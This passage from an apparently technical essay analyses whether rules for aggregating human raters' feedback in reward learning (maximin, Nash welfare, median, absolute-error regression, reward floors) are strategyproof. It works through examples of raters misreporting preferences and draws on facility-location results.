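The proof assumes that the learner picks a single response. If it can instead randomize between the two and maximizes the minimum of the raters' expected rewards, the same lie yields b with probability 4/7 and gains rater 1 only 1/7. Rater 1 can do better by reporting (1/2, −1/2). Response b then seems to be worth 3/8 to both raters. Giving a any probability would lower the minimum, so the learner always deploys b. This lie works better because it claims less enjoyment of b, and this learner favours whoever seems to be doing badly.

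Adding honest raters does not reduce the lie's effect. If 999 raters share rater 2's weights, rater 1 can still switch the response, and average reward falls from 0.5 to about 0.375. By contrast, when a learner maximises average reward over k raters, the damage from one profitable lie shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

Maximin also requires a common zero across raters, in addition to the common unit that averaging requires, and comparisons cannot supply that zero. Suppose the developer subtracts 1/2 from the directness of both responses, which only moves the zero point of that feature. Rater 1's rewards fall by 1/2 and rater 2's by 1/4, but no label changes. Under honest labels, the minimum reward across raters is now 0 for a and 1/8 for b, so the learner picks b without any rater lying. Average reward favours b by 1/16 both before and after the change.

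### The product of rewards

Nash welfare removes one motive for lying, because a rater gains nothing by scaling up all their reported rewards. If a rater multiplies them by ten, the product of raters' utilities rises tenfold for every policy, so the best policy stays the same.

Raters can still gain by misreporting how their options compare. Suppose two raters each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.8. If both report truthfully, the policy that maximises the product of expected rewards always deploys the compromise. If rater 1 instead reports a value of 0.25 for the compromise, the maximising policy deploys it two thirds of the time and rater 1's favourite the rest of the time. Rater 1's true expected reward rises from 0.80 to 0.87, and rater 2's falls from 0.80 to 0.53.

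In *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency*, Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012) report a similar obstacle in dividing goods without payments. The proportionally fair division, which corresponds to maximising Nash welfare, is easy to compute, but no truthful rule can implement it, so they design truthful rules that approximate it. Their guarantees do not transfer directly to raters, because raters all have to share one policy.

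### Distance to what raters want

Economists have long judged rules without payments by yes-or-no properties such as efficiency. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, propose measuring how far a strategyproof rule falls short of the best outcome. In their main example, a planner chooses where on a street to put a facility such as a library, and each person's loss is the distance from their home to the facility. The same model fits the earlier example of raters who wanted answers of 100, 200 and 600 words.

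The median minimises the total distance and is strategyproof, so requiring strategyproofness causes no welfare loss under this objective. Even if a group of raters coordinates its lies, it cannot make every member better off.

If the goal is instead to minimise the largest distance from any rater's preferred length, the best choice is the midpoint of the two extremes, 350 words, where that distance is 250. But under a midpoint rule, the rater who wants 600 could report 1,100 and get exactly 600. Procaccia and Tennenholtz show that even the best deterministic strategyproof rule can give a largest distance twice the optimum. The median never does worse than this, because it lies between the extremes, so its distance from any rater is at most the distance between them, which is twice the optimum.

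No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a factor below 2. If two raters have ideals at 0 and 1, a rule that always stays below 2 must choose some point y strictly between them. If the second rater's ideal is instead y, an honest report must produce a point strictly between 0 and y, for the same reason. That rater could get exactly y by reporting 1, so the rule is not strategyproof.

A randomized rule lowers the factor to 3/2, which Procaccia and Tennenholtz also prove is the best possible. The rule picks each extreme with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2. If the rater at the upper extreme exaggerates by t words, the midpoint moves t/2 closer to their ideal, for an expected gain of t/4. But the upper extreme moves t words beyond their ideal, and the expected loss of t/4 cancels the gain. In the example, the expected largest distance is 375 words, compared with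 an optimum of 250.

The welfare loss also depends on whether the developer takes the largest distance before or after averaging over the lottery. The factor of 3/2 applies to the expected value of the largest distance. If the developer first averages each rater's distance over the lottery, the results are 250, 200 and 250 words. The largest of these equals the optimum, so the rule causes no welfare loss by this measure. No lottery can do better, because the expected distances to the two extremes must add up to at least 500 words.

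*Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) covers the objectives in between. It combines distances by a p-norm, which adds up their p-th powers and takes the p-th root, so a larger p gives more weight to the people furthest away. The median loses a factor of at most

2^(1 − 1/p)

and no deterministic strategyproof rule improves on this. The factor is 1 for total distance, √2 for p = 2 and 2 for the largest distance. For the total of squared distances, without the root, it is therefore 2. A bare majority at 1 with everyone else at 0 comes close to this factor. The median is 1 and the mean about 1/2, and moving from the mean to the median doubles the total squared distance.

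### Why random dictatorship does better with distances

Away from a line, random dictatorship still keeps the price for total distance low. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the ideals of raters i and j, and let y be the best point. A detour through y is never shorter than the direct route, so d(i, j) ≤ d(i, y) + d(y, j). Adding this up over all pairs of different raters and dividing by k gives

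expected total distance ≤ (2 − 2/k) · lowest total distance

The survey *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) reports the same factor for a randomised rule on arbitrary networks. For every deterministic strategyproof rule on a circle, the worst-case loss factor grows at least in proportion to the number of people.

Random dictatorship can therefore lose a factor of k in reward but a factor of less than 2 in total distance. The instance with the shared second choice shows why. Each rater's favourite beats b by only 0.01, but any other rater's favourite gives them almost 1 less reward than their own. If shortfalls in reward were distances, two favourites within 0.01 of b could be at most 0.02 apart, so this profile, where strategyproofness loses so much reward, could not occur. Rewards for answers need not behave like distances, as the earlier case of two partisan answers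 and a fair one shows.

The zero welfare loss on a line also depends on the planner being able to choose any point. In *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games with Candidate Locations* (2020), the planner has to choose from a fixed list of locations, like a developer choosing among a few finished models. Under deterministic strategyproof rules, either the total or the largest distance can then be three times its minimum. Suppose the candidates are 0 and 1, 51 raters sit just below 1/2, and 49 sit at 1. A majority vote picks 0, with a total distance of about 74.5, while 1 would have given about 25.5.

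Offering two models and letting everyone use the one closer to their ideal may not ease the conflict. According to *Anchoring for Truthfulness* (2026), every deterministic strategyproof rule for placing two facilities can lose a factor that grows in proportion to the number of people, even when the objective is total distance.

### Fitting a model to people's scores

Regression extends the median to predictions based on many features. Suppose each rater scores one response, the developer fits a linear model to the scores, and each rater wants the prediction for their response to match their true score. If the developer minimises the total absolute error, each rater does best by reporting their true score. Procaccia and Tennenholtz trace their approach partly to the work of Dekel and colleagues (2010) on learning from self-interested people.

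To see why, fix the other raters' scores and let G(v) be the lowest total error they can have when the prediction for rater i's response is v. If rater i reports y, the fit minimises

G(v) + |v − y|

Moving v one unit closer to y always reduces the error on rater i's score by one unit. The fit therefore moves v towards y until it reaches y or until moving another unit would add more than one unit of error on the others' scores. The two points at which it must stop, one in each direction, depend only on the others' scores. The prediction is thus always the point closest to y in a fixed interval, so rater i can't bring it closer to their true score by reporting a false one, provided the developer breaks ties consistently.

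Minimizing squared error is not strategyproof, because scores further from the fitted value influence it more, so a rater can move the result toward their true score by exaggerating. If all raters score the same response, least squares gives the mean of their scores, which any one of them can shift.

Honesty also stops being optimal under absolute error when each rater gives several scores. Suppose the model makes one prediction, and three raters report the scores 1, 1, 0; 1, 1, 0; and 0, 0, 0. Five of the nine scores are 0, so the median is 0 and rater 1's total error is 2. If rater 1 changes their 0 to a 1, the median becomes 1 and their true error falls to 1, while the total true error rises from 4 to 5.

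The developer can prevent this by reducing each rater's n scores to their median mᵢ and then taking the median y of those. Each rater's total error Cᵢ rises with distance from mᵢ in either direction, so honesty is again optimal. If y* is the best prediction,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(y) ≤ Σᵢ [Cᵢ(mᵢ) + n|mᵢ − y|] ≤ Σᵢ [Cᵢ(mᵢ) + n|mᵢ − y*|] ≤ Σᵢ [2Cᵢ(mᵢ) + Cᵢ(y*)] ≤ 3 Σᵢ Cᵢ(y*)

The total error is at most three times the minimum, however many raters there are. Raters in reward learning usually give many judgements each, so reward learning resembles this case more than the case where each rater gives one score.

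### Limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise average reward subject to a floor on each person's reward. Each floor is a linear constraint in their impact space because every rater's reward is linear there. The floor might be the reward a person would get from a coin toss between the two responses or from random dictatorship. Setting everyone's floor at the highest attainable minimum reward produces a maximin policy. The solution always maximises a weighted average of rewards, with extra weight only for people exactly at their floor.

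They do not claim that these objectives keep strategyproofness, and a small example shows that floors can break it. Suppose the policy sets directness and caveats independently between −1 and 1, and a coin toss corresponds to 0 on both. Rater 1 has weights (1, 1/2) and rater 2 has weights (−3, 1).

| | Directness | Caveats | Rater 1's true reward | Rater 2's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | −1 | 1 | −1/2 | 4 |
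| Floor at 0, both honest | −1/2 | 1 | 0 | 5/2 |
| Floor at 0, rater 1 reports (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The floor makes rater 1 count three times as much as rater 2. If rater 1 hides that they like caveats, they appear to get nothing from caveats, so the learner has to compensate with more directness. If there were 999 raters like rater 2, the lie would still work and each of them would lose 3/2.

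A floor at the level of random dictatorship guarantees an honest rater at least what random dictatorship would have given them, whatever the others report, although the rater might still do better by lying.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a softer limit, public spirit, which lets a rater lose something if the average gains enough. Suppose a rater's loss relative to the coin toss may be up to a third of the average gain. The policy without a floor is then acceptable, because rater 1 loses 1/2, which is less than a third of the average gain of 7/4. But if rater 1 reports (1, 0), the learner sets directness to −1/4, and rater 1's reward rises from −1/2 to 1/4, a larger increase than the same lie produces under the floor.

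On the language-model data, floors lowered welfare because a small number of annotators had binding floors, and including them left everybody else much worse off. Those few annotators have far more influence than they would if the objective were an average over all 2,387 annotators, so they would also have the most to gain from misreporting.

### Should an objective be chosen because honesty is cheap?

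A developer could avoid the welfare loss from strategyproofness by adopting total distance as the objective. One objection is that developers should first choose an objective that expresses what matters about the outcome, and only then measure how much welfare is lost by requiring strategyproofness. Changing the objective does not change what happens to the raters. In the skewed population where 60% of raters mildly like a feature and 40% strongly dislike it, the median learner raises the feature to its maximum. That choice is optimal if the objective counts how many raters get the level they prefer, but the 40% are as badly off as they were under the original objective.

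Strategyproofness causes no welfare loss under total distance partly because that objective assumes that every rater minds a unit of distance equally. If the rater who wants 600 words minds each word five times as much as the other two, the best length is 600, with a total loss of 900, while the median length gives a loss of 2,100. A developer who knew this could give that rater five votes, and the weighted median would still be strategyproof. But if the developer had to ask the raters how much they mind, all three would claim to mind five times as much in order to get the extra votes.

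Defenders of equal counting can reply that nobody can verify how strongly a rater feels. A hesitant rater may care as much as a decisive one. Equal counting might then be the fairest way to treat people whose strength of feeling is unknown, which would be a reason to adopt it even if nobody lied.

The reply is persuasive about individual reports, but it doesn't show that intensity is irrelevant to welfare. A developer can keep average reward as the objective and look for the best rule that doesn't rely on how strongly each rater claims to feel. Sometimes that rule will be a simple majority. In the skewed population, it is the earlier rule requiring 91% support before raising the feature. To set that threshold, the developer needs an estimate of how strongly supporters and opponents typically feel, perhaps from people with no stake in the model. A developer who had removed intensity from the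 objective would have no reason to collect that estimate.
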